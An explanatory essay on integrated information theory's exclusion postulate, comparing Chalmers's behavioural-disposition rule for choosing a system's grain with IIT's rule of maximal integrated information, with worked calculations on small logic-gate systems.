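# Integrated Information Theory's Exclusion Postulate and the Grain of Consciousness

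## What is grain, and how can behavioral dispositions fix it?

The grain at which someone describes a physical system is the size of the units and the length of the time steps they use. A neuroscientist can describe a brain as two hemispheres, billions of neurons or a far larger number of molecules, and can follow it in tenths of a second or in microseconds. For most purposes the choice is a matter of convenience, but it matters much more in theories that tie consciousness to causal organization, the pattern in which the parts of a system affect one another. A brain has a different pattern at each grain, so such a theory needs a rule for which pattern experience depends on.

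The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), proposed describing a system at a grain fine enough to determine how it would behave. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, instead uses the grain at which a quantity called integrated information is greatest. This rule is part of the theory's exclusion postulate. Both rules assume that one system can have several correct descriptions, which a very small system can illustrate.

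### One system, two matrices

Suppose there are two units, A and B, each of which is on (1) or off (0). If both are on, each has a 90 percent chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise, each has a 10 percent chance. The units update independently, so the probability of any next state of the pair is the product of the probabilities of each unit's next state.

| Pair set to | next 00 | next 01 | next 10 | next 11 |
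|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

This is a transition probability matrix. Each row gives the probability that each possible next state would have if someone set the pair to that row's state, whether or not the pair ever reaches that state by itself.

We can also describe the same pair as one macro unit, M, which is on when both micro units, A and B, are on, and off otherwise. The three states in which M is off have identical rows, each with a 0.01 chance of leading to 11, so M has its own matrix.

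| M set to | next off | next on |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| on | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Time steps can be coarser too. Sampling M every second step gives a third matrix, in which an "on" state leads to "on" with probability 0.658 and an "off" state leads to "on" with probability 0.018. In *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018) build their macro elements from one or more micro elements over one or more micro updates.

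Not every grouping works this well. Suppose we group the four states by A alone and ignore B. The chance that A is on at the next step is 0.1 from 10 and 0.9 from 11, so the group containing both states has no single chance that A will be on next. We could enter the average, 0.5, in the table, but it would be wrong for both states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats a coarse description's failure to reproduce the underlying dynamics as a defect that must be small for the description to be usable.

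There are fifteen ways to sort four states into groups. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) arranges these groupings along paths from fine to coarse. One path begins with every state separate, then joins two states, then three, then all four. M is the third grouping on this path, with three states together and the fourth alone.

A coarser description of a system leaves out detail but can make the system easier to predict. In a four-state example from *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), each of the first three states can lead to any of those three with equal probability. Someone who tracks the individual states can't predict which of the three will come next, but someone who treats them as a single macro state can predict the next macro state with certainty. Both descriptions are true of the system, so we can't choose a grain just by asking which description is true.

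### Automata with parts and without

A matrix over whole states does not show which part does what, and this matters to Chalmers. M has two states and no parts. Its lack of parts makes it similar to a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with sets of inputs, internal states and outputs, and a table that gives the next state and the output for every pair of state and input. The internal states are labels without components, so the table cannot relate one component of a state to another.

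Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, introduced the combinatorial state automaton to put the parts back. Its total state is a list of component states, and each component has its own rule for how its next state depends on the whole previous list and on the inputs. The pair A and B, written as [A, B] with a rule for each, is a two-component example. (Chalmers's basic definition is deterministic, though he notes that simple changes extend it to machines with probabilities.)

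Every combinatorial state automaton with finitely many states has the same input-output behavior as some finite-state automaton, so the added structure brings no extra computing power. It does change how hard it is for a physical system to implement the machine, that is, to have a causal structure that mirrors the machine's formal structure. On Chalmers's account, the physical system must divide into distinct regions, one for each component of the machine, and the physical states of each region must map to the states of its component. Whenever the regions are in states that correspond to a given list of component states, and the system receives the corresponding input, this must cause the system to enter the states and produce the outputs that the machine's rules specify.

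"Whenever" here covers states and inputs that never come up. Chalmers was answering an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that a rock implements every finite-state automaton. Putnam divided seven minutes of the rock's history into seven physical states that never repeat and labeled them alternately A and B, so that the rock "runs" a machine that cycles between two states. Chalmers replied that the labels describe only what happened. Had the surroundings been slightly different, the rock might have gone from an A state to something that is not B. And if the automaton's table also has states C and D, which this run never visits, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. In terms of the matrices above, Putnam checked only the entries that one history used, but implementation requires every row.

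Chalmers found that this reply was not enough for machines whose states lack parts. A device with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is put has enough orderly states to implement any finite-state automaton that takes no inputs, including the states the automaton never visits. Inputs make this harder, but a memory of past inputs can overcome the difficulty. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the simple machine is given a dial and a memory of all its past inputs, it implements the prime-tester too. Each possible history of inputs now leaves it in a distinct physical state, which can stand for whatever state the prime-tester would have reached.

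Requiring separate parts blocks this trick for any system we could build. Each region must behave correctly for every possible combination of the other regions' states, including combinations that never actually occur. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) gives the example of an automaton with 1,000 components of ten states each. It has 10^1000 possible total states, and the physical system must make the right transition from every one of them.

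Chalmers acknowledges two problems with the account. First, it admits certain imaginary systems in which every component stores the entire previous state of all the others. With three components, such a system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10^47 times larger after a hundred steps. None could exist in practice, but he thinks a better definition would exclude them. Second, the requirement that components occupy distinct regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory can move a value between physical locations as space becomes free, and we would still want to count the value as a component. But some condition of this kind is necessary, because without it a "component" could be any arbitrary grouping of whole-system states, and implementing the machine with parts would be no harder than implementing it without them.

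### The "fine enough grain" clause

Chalmers proposes a principle of organizational invariance, under which any system that shares a conscious system's organization at a fine enough grain has experiences of exactly the same kind. Two systems share an organization if they have the same number of components, the same possible states for each component, and the same dependencies among components and on inputs. On this principle, a system's material matters only through what it does. Chalmers supports the principle with thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace a person's neurons. He presents it as a law of nature, so he allows that a system with the same organization but no experience is conceivable.

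Chalmers points out that a physical system has organization at many levels, depending on how finely we divide it into parts and how finely we divide the states of those parts. At a very coarse level, the two hemispheres of a brain probably form a simple two-component system, but we can infer almost nothing about a person from that. Chalmers therefore chooses a level "fine enough to determine a system's behavioral dispositions" (the dispositional rule). A disposition is what the system would do in response to a possible input, including inputs it never receives.

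The pair A and B can illustrate the test, although a system without inputs has only minimal dispositions. If we connect a lamp that shines when both units are on, M's matrix gives the probability of every future pattern of light, so the coarse grain is fine enough for this system. If we instead give A and B one lamp each, M no longer determines what the system does. When M is off, the pair might be in state 10, with A's lamp shining, or in 01, with B's, so we have to describe the system in terms of A and B. Nothing inside the pair has changed, but the rule gives a different answer because there is more behavior to account for. Anyone applying the rule must therefore first decide what counts as an output.

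For the brain, Chalmers thinks that the level of neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be. "Fine enough" sets a minimum, and finer descriptions also determine behavior, so he is not claiming that exactly one level is right. Going finer than necessary makes the principle safer but less informative, because it then applies to fewer pairs of systems. Two brains that match molecule by molecule also match neuron by neuron, but the reverse need not hold.

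Noise also puts a practical limit on how much detail behavior could require. Small physical differences can grow into large ones in chaotic systems, so one might worry that no finite description would be fine enough. Chalmers answers that biological systems are full of noise, which would swamp the tenth decimal place of any quantity in the brain. A discrete description may fail to reproduce exactly what a person does on some occasion and still give behavior the person could have produced had the noise been slightly different. That seems the right standard for a disposition in a noisy system.

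### Why matching behavior is not enough

The dispositional rule uses dispositions to select the grain, then compares systems' internal organization at that grain. It does not imply that systems with the same dispositions have the same experiences, a claim Chalmers rejects. The zero-outputting machine and the prime-tester respond identically to every input, but one performs long calculations that the other doesn't. Chalmers also cites the philosopher Ned Block's giant lookup table, which stores a suitable output for every possible series of inputs. Such a table might match a person's responses and have no mind. Even two systems that both have minds could behave alike while differing mentally.

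Two systems with the same organization must also be in corresponding states to have the same experience. A sleeping twin could have the same organization as a waking person without sharing their experience.

The wording of the rule leaves a gap. By a standard result in automata theory, which Chalmers mentions, any two finite-state automata with the same input-output behavior implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behavior. If a description without parts could count as "fine enough", all behavioral duplicates would share an organization that determines their dispositions, and the principle would imply that their experiences are identical. In the single-lamp example, a device with one switch and M's matrix has the same organization as the pair A and B described as M, and that description determines everything the lamp does.

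Chalmers's remedy is to reject finite-state automata as the basis for a theory of mind and use combinatorial ones. Taken literally, this does not solve the problem, because a combinatorial automaton could have just one component. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* gives a more helpful version of the rule, in which the relevant level is one "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". A description must then include how the behavior comes about. The interaction between A and B is part of how the lamp comes to shine, and the one-switch device has no such interaction, so it is ruled out. Chalmers probably needs this reading, and it fits his habit of working at the level of neurons. How much of the causation a description must include is still partly a matter of judgment.

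The rule allows a physical object to have more than one organization. A brain or a computer implements many automata at once, and Chalmers accepts that a powerful enough computer running two suitable AI programs would have two minds. He suggests ascribing mental properties to a system together with a particular automaton it implements, rather than to the physical object alone.

### A rule without behavior

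Integrated information theory leads to a much more restrictive view. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) try to account for the properties of experience in physical terms. Integrated information is, roughly, the degree to which a system as a whole has power over its own states beyond what its parts have separately. Researchers can calculate it at any grain, but the theory applies the measure at the grain where it is greatest, as Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) explain in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*. In *Can the macro beat the micro?*, Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argued that causal power can be stronger at a coarser grain than at the finest one. According to *Intrinsic units*, a later article on how the theory identifies a system's grain, two micro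 units are enough for this to happen. The system's effects on the outside world play no part in the choice of grain.

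## How does integrated information theory derive a rule about grain from experience?

Proponents of integrated information theory start from features that every experience has, which they call axioms, and try to work out what a physical system must be like to account for them. We must be able to find an axiom in our own experience without inferring it, and an experience without it must be inconceivable. They don't start from behavior, because a dreaming person has experiences while doing very little.

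Albantakis and colleagues list five axioms, in addition to the fact that experience exists. They pair each axiom with a postulate, which is a requirement on the substrate of consciousness. The substrate is the set of physical units that supports an experience. For them, to exist physically is to have cause-effect power, the ability to be affected and to produce effects. We find out whether something has this power by intervening on it. Ideally, a transition probability matrix captures all of a system's cause-effect power.

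| Axiom | Every experience is | The substrate's cause-effect power must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | for the one who has it | act within the substrate itself |
| Information | specific | select one particular cause state and effect state |
| Integration | a single whole | belong to the whole set of units, not to separate parts |
| Exclusion | definite, with neither less nor more in it than it has | belong to exactly this set of units |
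| Composition | structured | include the powers of overlapping subsets of units |

An example of exclusion is that someone looking at their bedroom sees the whole scene in front of them. They do not see just its left side, and they do not see the wall behind their head.

Most experiences also seem to take place in space, flow through time and belong to a self. Albantakis and colleagues leave these features off the list because we can conceive of experiences without them, and they think that dreams, meditation and drugs can produce such experiences.

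### The exclusion postulate in 2014 and 2023

Grain was originally part of the exclusion axiom. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presented version 3.0 of the theory, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) made three claims in that axiom. At any time there is only one experience with its full content, rather than several partial ones superimposed. Each experience has definite borders. Each also has a spatial and temporal grain, meaning that it flows at a particular speed and has a certain resolution, so we can make some distinctions but not finer ones. Under their postulate, among overlapping sets of elements, only the set with the most integrated information across all choices of elements, space and time could be conscious.

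In version 4.0, the axiom is only that experience is definite, or "this whole". It no longer includes speed and resolution, which would be hard to keep because Albantakis and colleagues count temporal flow among the things an experience could lack, and an experience that doesn't flow has no speed. They now introduce grain in the postulate, adding that "units, updates, and states must have a definite grain."

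Proponents of integrated information theory choose both the units and the grain by the principle of maximal existence, "what exists is what exists the most". When candidate systems overlap, only the one with the greatest claim to exist as a single entity exists. System integrated information (φ_s) measures that claim, and the system with the highest φ_s is called a complex. In one example, unit a has a φ_s of 0.06 by itself, a and B together have 0.17, and a, B and C together have 0.13. The complex is therefore a and B. The other two candidates do not exist as conscious entities, although each has some integrated information.

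The theory scores each candidate using the principle of minimal existence, "nothing exists more than the least it exists". If dividing a system in one place makes little difference, it is barely a single system, however strongly its units interact elsewhere. The theory therefore measures φ_s across the division that makes the least difference, and takes the lower of the system's cause and effect scores.

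Deriving this rule from the axiom takes three inferences. The first goes from a definite experience to a definite substrate, the second from a definite substrate to a single grain, and the third from a single grain to the one with the largest φ_s. Each inference needs a premise that does not come from introspection.

### From a definite experience to a definite substrate

The philosopher Tim Bayne (2018) argued in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* that a useful axiom must be self-evident and must also constrain theories of consciousness. He concluded that none of the theory's five axioms does both.

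The exclusion axiom seems to lose one of these qualities as it gains the other. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, defend it by asking us to imagine an experience with more or less in it than our current one. That experience would also be definite, because it would contain exactly what it contained, but the same is true of anything. Bayne objects to the information axiom on the same grounds, since everything, not just experience, is the particular way it is. If exclusion means only this, it is certainly true, but it implies nothing about the brain.

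The axiom has consequences only if "definite" means having no borderline cases, so that there is always a fact about whether something belongs to an experience. A cloud isn't definite in this sense, because no fact determines which droplets at its edge belong to it. Not everyone agrees that consciousness is definite. In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne, “On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness”*, the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch reports that Bayne interprets exclusion as the claim that consciousness is not vague and objects that other philosophers, including David Papineau and Michael Tye, reject that claim.

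The philosopher Adam Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, points out that a tomato seen from the corner of the eye appears to have a less determinate shape than one seen directly. This may look like a counterexample to the axiom, but a defender can answer that the person is definitely having a blurry experience. A real counterexample would be a case in which there was no fact about whether the person was experiencing the tomato at all, and it is hard to see how introspection could find such a case or rule it out.

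Even if experience is definite in the stronger sense, it does not immediately follow that its substrate is too, because an experience can have properties that its substrate lacks. An experience of red, for example, doesn't need red neurons. In his reply to Mørch, Bayne says that introspection reveals what it is like to be him, but doesn't purport to reveal what reality must be like for him to have that experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* identifies a similar gap in the theory's first step, which infers cause-effect power from the existence of experience. Epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have causes but no effects, accept that experience exists but deny that it has cause-effect power.

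The theory can narrow this gap by identifying an experience with a cause-effect structure (Φ-structure), the full pattern of causes, effects and their overlaps that a complex specifies. Identical things share all their properties, so if the experience is definite, the structure is too. The structure depends on the powers of particular units, so it could hardly be definite if there were no fact about which units those were. This is a good argument for anyone who accepts the identity, but the identity is a hypothesis that introspection does not reveal. Relying on it means defending the postulate with another part of the theory rather than deriving it from experience alone.

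### From a definite substrate to a single grain

Even if we knew exactly which region of someone's cortex supported their experience, we could still describe that region at many grains, all with the same sharp borders. Definite borders therefore don't determine a grain.

The 2014 axiom made the derivation shorter by attributing a grain to experience itself, but the resolution of an experience may differ from that of the mechanism behind it. A clock that shows only hours and minutes can contain a crystal that vibrates thousands of times a second. Likewise, a person might see two quick flashes as one because of neurons whose states change much faster than the flashes do. We therefore can't infer much about the length of the substrate's time steps from how fast experience seems to flow.

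In version 4.0, the best support for a single grain again comes from the identity between experiences and structures. A system has different structures at different grains. Tononi and Boly note that a complex of *n* binary units can specify at most 2^*n* − 1 distinctions, which are the causes and effects that its subsets specify. The pair A and B from the earlier example could have up to three distinctions, one for A, one for B and one for both together. The same pair could have only one if described as the single macro unit M. An experience can't be identical to two different structures, so it must belong to one grain.

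This gives us one grain for each experience, but it does not rule out a second experience at another grain in the same place. The neurons might support one experience and their molecules another. Oizumi and colleagues would exclude this by claiming that there is only one experience at a time. But when we introspect, we find only our own experience, and we would find the same if another experience shared our neurons. The possibility is not obviously absurd either, since Chalmers accepts two minds in one computer. To exclude it, the theory needs a principle for comparing overlapping candidates for consciousness and excluding all but one.

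### From a single grain to the largest value

Many rules would give a definite grain, such as always choosing the finest one or the one with the smallest φ_s above zero. Choosing the finest grain has some support within the theory, because Albantakis and colleagues hold that we should ideally account for what exists in terms of the smallest units we can observe and manipulate, so that nothing is left out.

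Tononi and Boly say that the principle of maximal existence gives a "sufficient reason" for choosing the maximum. Among candidates for existence over the same substrate, the one with the greatest claim to existence should be the one that exists. Albantakis and colleagues add a reason for excluding the others. If a set of units exists as a complex because it has the most φ_s, then overlapping sets with less φ_s must not exist as complexes.

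That conditional is reasonable, but a critic can reject its first half. Perhaps having *some* φ_s is enough to make a set of units a conscious entity. In the example above, a, B and C together scored 0.13, so they form an irreducible whole. They are excluded only because two of them scored 0.17. Ordinary objects don't exclude each other in this way. A company, for example, doesn't stop existing because one of its departments works together more closely than the company as a whole.

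Tononi and Boly accept this for ordinary objects. They think that organs, neurons and proteins can be highly integrated, and that describing them helps neuroscientists understand how the brain works. But on their view these things exist only for something else, such as an observer, while only a complex exists for itself. The principle applies to this special kind of existence, so the company isn't a counterexample. But for the same reason, we can't support the principle with familiar cases where the strongest candidate excludes the others.

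The rule also requires φ_s to have a largest value. If we could keep dividing units or adding more of them forever, φ_s might have no maximum. Tononi and Boly therefore assume that the universe has a finite number of units and a finest grain. These are assumptions about physics, and nothing in experience supports them. Even if they are true, two candidates could tie for the largest value.

The grain selected may also depend on which quantity is maximized. The theory uses φ_s to select a complex, but it defines another quantity, Φ, as the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations in the complex's structure. Tononi and Boly take Φ to measure the quantity of consciousness, which they also call the degree of intrinsic existence. So "what exists the most" could plausibly mean what has the most Φ. Ten binary units can specify up to 1,023 distinctions, but grouping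 them into five binary macro units lowers the limit to 31. The finer grain could then have the larger Φ even if the coarser grain had the larger φ_s.

Proponents can answer that the principle applies to one requirement for existence at a time. When we choose the units, the requirement is that the system be a single whole, as measured by φ_s. Its internal structure is considered later. This answer is consistent, but the axiom does not require it. In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues instead selected the complex by measuring the irreducibility of its whole conceptual structure, the predecessor of the Φ-structure.

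Pautz asks what feature of experience increases when Φ does. He was writing about earlier versions of the theory, in which Φ measures the "level" of consciousness. Intensity and complexity don't fit, because Tononi says that someone staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious. Nor do the determinacy of an experience and the availability of its content for thought and action, because both have upper limits and Φ has none. The remaining candidate is the range of experiences a person is able to have. But if someone looking at a white screen lost their capacity to smell without noticing, their level of consciousness would fall while their experience stayed exactly the same, which Pautz considers a very odd result. He concludes that the theory isn't yet clear enough to test, not that it is false.

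The same problem affects the choice of grain. If φ_s or Φ corresponded to something we could recognize in experience, we could ask whether the winning grain had the most of it. Without that correspondence, saying that a grain "exists the most" means little more than that it has the highest value of φ_s or Φ.

A detailed account of how structures determine the qualities of experience would give another way to test a proposed grain, since the structure at the wrong grain should predict the wrong experience. Pautz argues that the theory had provided only the principle that similar structures go with similar experiences. We might infer from this principle that two of a person's experiences are more alike than either is like a third, but not whether they are experiences of color or of smell. Albantakis and colleagues cite later attempts to explain why space feels extended. These are closer to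 what such a test would need, but they cover only one feature of experience.

### Inference to a good explanation

The theory's proponents do not claim to deduce the postulates from the axioms. Oizumi and colleagues called the postulates unproven assumptions, although they also wrote of "translating" the axioms into postulates, which suggested a tighter connection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tononi described the step in 2015 as an inference to the best explanation. Albantakis and colleagues call it an "inference to a good explanation". They still wrote of translation in their January 2023 preprint, but in the version published that October they "formulate" the axioms as postulates.

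This reply is fair. An explanation need not follow logically from what it explains, so the gaps in the three inferences do not refute the rule. In Bayne's example, wet streets can be good evidence of rain even though something else might have wet them. But he says such an argument must show that its explanation is better than the alternatives, and in 2018 he found that the theory's proponents had not considered any. Calling the explanation "good" instead of "best" doesn't remove the need for a comparison, because a finest-grain rule or Chalmers's dispositional rule might be good too.

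Albantakis and colleagues judge explanations by their scope, unity, precision, coherence, simplicity and testable predictions. The exclusion rule does well on unity because the same principle selects a system's cause and effect states, its borders, its grain and the distinctions in its structure. Someone who preferred the finest grain would need a separate rule for borders. The exclusion rule has no clear advantage in simplicity, since a finest-grain rule doesn't require a search through all possible grains. On testable predictions, Pautz notes that it may be impossible in practice to obtain accurate values of Φ for a system as complex as the human brain.

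Mørch suggests that introspection and experiment could support each other. If experiments on people who can report their experiences confirmed a postulate, this would be evidence that its proponents had described the corresponding axiom correctly. The axiom would then help justify applying the postulate to unresponsive patients, animals very different from us and artificial intelligence, where we have no agreed way to check for consciousness. Bayne doubts that introspection can support that extension. He thinks it might at most show what all human experience has in common, and human experience could be highly unusual. He sees no reason to assume that an octopus's experience must be unified because ours is. The same doubt applies to exclusion, so even a rule that is right about the grain in human brains could be wrong about other systems.

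## How is the grain with the most integrated information found?

To apply the exclusion rule, we would calculate φ_s for every set of units at every grain and, wherever sets overlap, keep the one with the highest value. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) sets out the measure used in version 4.0 of the theory, and *Intrinsic units* extends it to macro units. The smallest example in the later article has only two units, so we can follow the calculation by hand.

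### Scoring two gates at the finest grain

The units, A and B, are noisy AND gates. An AND gate turns on only when all its inputs are on, and each of these gates takes input from itself and the other. If both are on, each has a 0.95 chance of being on at the next step. Otherwise the chance is 0.05, or 0.06 for a gate that is off while its neighbor is on.

We start with the pair's transition probabilities.

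| Pair set to | A on next | B on next | Both off next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9025 |
| 01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.8930 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.8930 |
| 11 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

Suppose both gates are currently off. The candidates at this grain are A alone, B alone and the pair. When we score A alone, B is part of the background. To measure A's effects, we leave the background in its current state. To measure its causes, we use the current state to work out how likely each past state of the background was. With B off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on next whether it is on or off now. A therefore has no effect on its own next state, and its φ_s is zero. The same is true of B.

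For the pair, we next find the effect that its current state specifies. Each possible next state gets a score:

p(next | current) × log2[ p(next | current) / p(next) ]

Here p(next) is the average probability of that next state across all four rows. The logarithm measures how much the current state raises the probability of the next one. The factor in front lowers the score if the system would often end up in a different state. "Both off" has a probability of 0.9025 after the current state and an average probability of 0.673, so it scores 0.383. The other next states are less likely after the current state than on average, so their scores are negative and "both off" is the specified effect.

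The calculation for causes is similar, but it multiplies by the probability that a given past state came before the current one, assuming all past states were equally likely beforehand. Given that both gates are off now, three past states are almost equally probable. "Both off" (00) has a probability of 0.335, and 01 and 10 have 0.332 each. "Both off" has the highest score, 0.142, by a narrow margin.

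We then test whether the pair does this as a whole. To cut the connection from B to A, we replace B's input with noise that is equally often on and off. A's chance of staying off falls from 0.95 to 0.945, the average of its chances with B off and with B on. If we cut the connection from A to B as well, the chance that both gates stay off falls from 0.9025 to 0.8930. The losses for the specified effect and cause are:

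φ_e = 0.9025 × log2(0.9025 / 0.8930) = 0.014

φ_c = 0.335 × log2(0.9025 / 0.8930) = 0.005

In a larger system, we would repeat this for every way of splitting the units, including splits that cut connections in only one direction. Cutting more connections usually does more damage, so we divide each loss by the number of connections that the split could cut. The split with the smallest loss per connection is the weakest, and we use its original loss. In this example, cutting one connection or both gives the same loss per connection, and the published value is the loss from cutting both.

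The pair's φ_s is the lower of φ_c and φ_e, which is 0.005. This is low because an AND gate that is off will probably stay off whatever its neighbor does. In this state, the gates affect each other only by shifting the probability of turning on between 0.05 and 0.06.

### Building a macro unit

If we considered only the finest grain, the pair would be the complex, since 0.005 is more than zero. But we also have to consider A and B as one macro unit. We define a macro unit by choosing its constituents, the number of updates it spans, and a mapping from its constituents' states to its own state.

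*Intrinsic units* requires every unit to have exactly two states. If a unit had three or more, mechanisms inside it would have to distinguish them, and the analysis would attribute to the macro grain causal power that belongs to a finer one. The units of a complex can have different grains, so one complex could contain both micro and macro units.

Coarse-graining treats the constituents as interchangeable, so the macro unit's state depends only on how many of them are on, and 01 and 10 must count as the same state. This works for groups of similar parts, but a neuron's synapses, cell body and axon do different jobs, and averaging over them would hide those differences. Black-boxing avoids this by giving the macro unit the state of one output part at the end of the time step. The other parts still help to determine that output, but they cannot directly affect other units. In 2018, Marshall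 and colleagues described the two methods as ends of a continuum. *Intrinsic units* allows any mapping to two states.

This freedom needs a limit, because otherwise we could call two unconnected gates a single unit and count it as integrated. *Intrinsic units* therefore requires a macro unit to be "maximally irreducible within". Its constituents, considered as a system, must have a φ_s above zero and higher than that of any other system we could build from them at the same or a finer time step. In one example, each unit has a φ_s of 0.024 by itself, but a pair of weakly connected neighbors has only 0.005, so the pair can't be a macro unit. It can be one if the connection is much stronger.

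A macro unit's borders should be the ones that give the whole complex the most φ_s. Unlike a complex, the unit itself doesn't need to have a higher φ_s than larger or partly overlapping sets. Two macro units in the same complex can't share constituents, since that would count the same causal power twice.

The 2018 method of Marshall and colleagues had no separate test for macro units. It cut macro systems between their micro elements, which often divided a macro unit. *Intrinsic units* rejects such cuts because, if a system exists for itself as a set of macro units, its integration should depend on the connections between those units.

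The two gates pass the new test because together they have 0.005 of integrated information, while each gate alone has zero. Their four states can be mapped to "on" and "off" in sixteen ways, two of which are useless because they give every state the same label. Of the remaining fourteen, the best mapping makes the macro unit, α, on only when both gates are on.

To set α to "off", we set the gates to 00, 01 and 10 equally often and average the results.

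| α set to | next off | next on |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| on | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

The formulas above give α a value of 0.863 for its specified effect and 0.788 for its specified cause. A system with only one unit can't be divided, so all of this information counts as integrated, and α's φ_s is the smaller of the two values, 0.788. This is more than 150 times the pair's φ_s. Under version 4.0, the two gates form a complex with one macro unit.

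This result depends on some small details. If we removed the extra 0.01 that each gate gets from its neighbor, α's matrix would hardly change, but the pair's φ_s would fall to zero and α would no longer be an acceptable unit. A nearly undetectable influence between the gates thus decides whether α can exist at all. (The macro unit M described earlier has this problem. When A and B are both off in that example, neither affects the other's next state, so M could not be a unit of a complex.)

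The result also depends on the gates' current state, even with the same matrix. If both gates were on, changing either one would strongly affect the other, and the same formulas would give the pair a φ_s of about 1.67. A system with just one two-state unit can't have a φ_s above 1, so the finer grain would have the higher value instead.

### Why a coarser description can score higher

α is more predictable than the pair. When both gates are off, there is a 0.90 chance that they will both be off next, but α has a 0.997 chance of staying off, because it is still off if just one gate turns on. α's state also reveals more about its own past. Three micro states were almost equally likely to have come before "both off". α groups them together, so if α is off now, it was probably off before, with a probability of 0.91. The theory's proponents call unpredictable effects indeterminism, and they call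 the convergence of many past states on one present state degeneracy.

Some of α's advantage comes from how we intervene. At the micro grain we set the gates to 11 a quarter of the time, but at the macro grain we set α to "on" half the time. With the original weights, α's φ_s would be about 0.36 instead of 0.788. The change in weights accounts for more than half of α's φ_s, but α would still have the higher φ_s without it, since 0.36 is far more than 0.005.

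Hoel and colleagues first demonstrated such gains in 2013 with a simpler measure, effective information. It measures how much we learn, on average, about a system's next state by setting its current state, when we set every state equally often. In the four-state system described earlier, each of the first three states leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. Setting the system to one of the first three states gives us log2(4/3), or 0.415 bits, because it rules out only one of four possible next states. Setting it to the fourth gives us 2 bits, so the average over all four states is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states together, we have two states that each always lead to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

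Effective information doesn't measure whether a system is a single whole, so in 2016 Hoel and colleagues repeated the test with integrated information, using simulated logic gates, and again found gains at the macro level. In *Consilience in Causation* (2025), Comolatti and Hoel found that macro descriptions can beat micro ones under every measure of causation they tested. The gains were larger when the micro description had more noise and more degeneracy. The effect is therefore not specific to one formula, but these results don't show which formula, if any, is relevant to consciousness.

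*Intrinsic units* has a four-gate example of coarse-graining under version 4.0. The gates form two pairs. Each gate is very likely to turn on when both gates in the other pair are on, and its own partner influences it less. When all the gates are off, each pair has a φ_s of 0.044, the highest value for any set of micro units, while all four gates together have 0.020. If we treat each pair as a macro unit that is on when both its gates are on, the two macro units mostly copy each other, and the system they form has a φ_s of 1.004.

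Black-boxing can increase integrated information even when there is no noise to remove. Marshall and colleagues studied three XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Every signal between the gates passed through a COPY element, which repeats its input one step later, so there were nine elements in total. By itself, a COPY element had no power over the next state of the gate it fed, because that state depended equally on the gate's other input, which was unknown.

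Marshall and colleagues then put each XOR gate in a black box with its two COPY elements and used time steps twice as long. Any two of the boxes now jointly determined the state of the third. Cutting the system anywhere disrupted all three of these relationships, while a cut among the nine elements could disrupt only one. Integrated information rose from 0.25 to 1.875. (These are values of Φ under the theory's previous version, so we can't compare them with the values of φ_s above.)

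*Intrinsic units* reports the same kind of result under version 4.0, using eight noisy units. The highest φ_s for any set of micro units is 0.135. A system of two black boxes, each containing four units and spanning two updates, has a φ_s of 1.118.

### The revised measure

In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) argue that version 4.0 is mistaken in scoring a unit highest when it is perfectly predictable. They consider a single unit that always stays in its current state. An experimenter can set it to "on" and then to "off" and see that it behaves differently. But if nobody interferes, a unit that is on can only stay on. They conclude that the unit has no alternatives of its own, so it can't make a difference to itself.

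They therefore keep the old score for how strongly a system picks out one state, now called intrinsic specification, and add a second score for whether other states are available, called intrinsic differentiation. For a specified effect, differentiation is −log2 of the effect's probability given the current state. It is zero if the effect is certain and rises as the effect becomes less likely. They also calculate it for the specified cause. The revised φ_s is the lowest of the scores for specification, differentiation and integration, on both the cause and effect sides.

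For a single unit that keeps its state with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.5, this reduces to:

φ_s = min{ p log2(2p), −log2(p) }

| *p* | Specification | Differentiation | Revised φ_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 0.99 | 0.976 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The older measure equals the specification column, so it is highest at *p* = 1. The revised measure is highest at *p* = 0.744, where the unit changes state about a quarter of the time.

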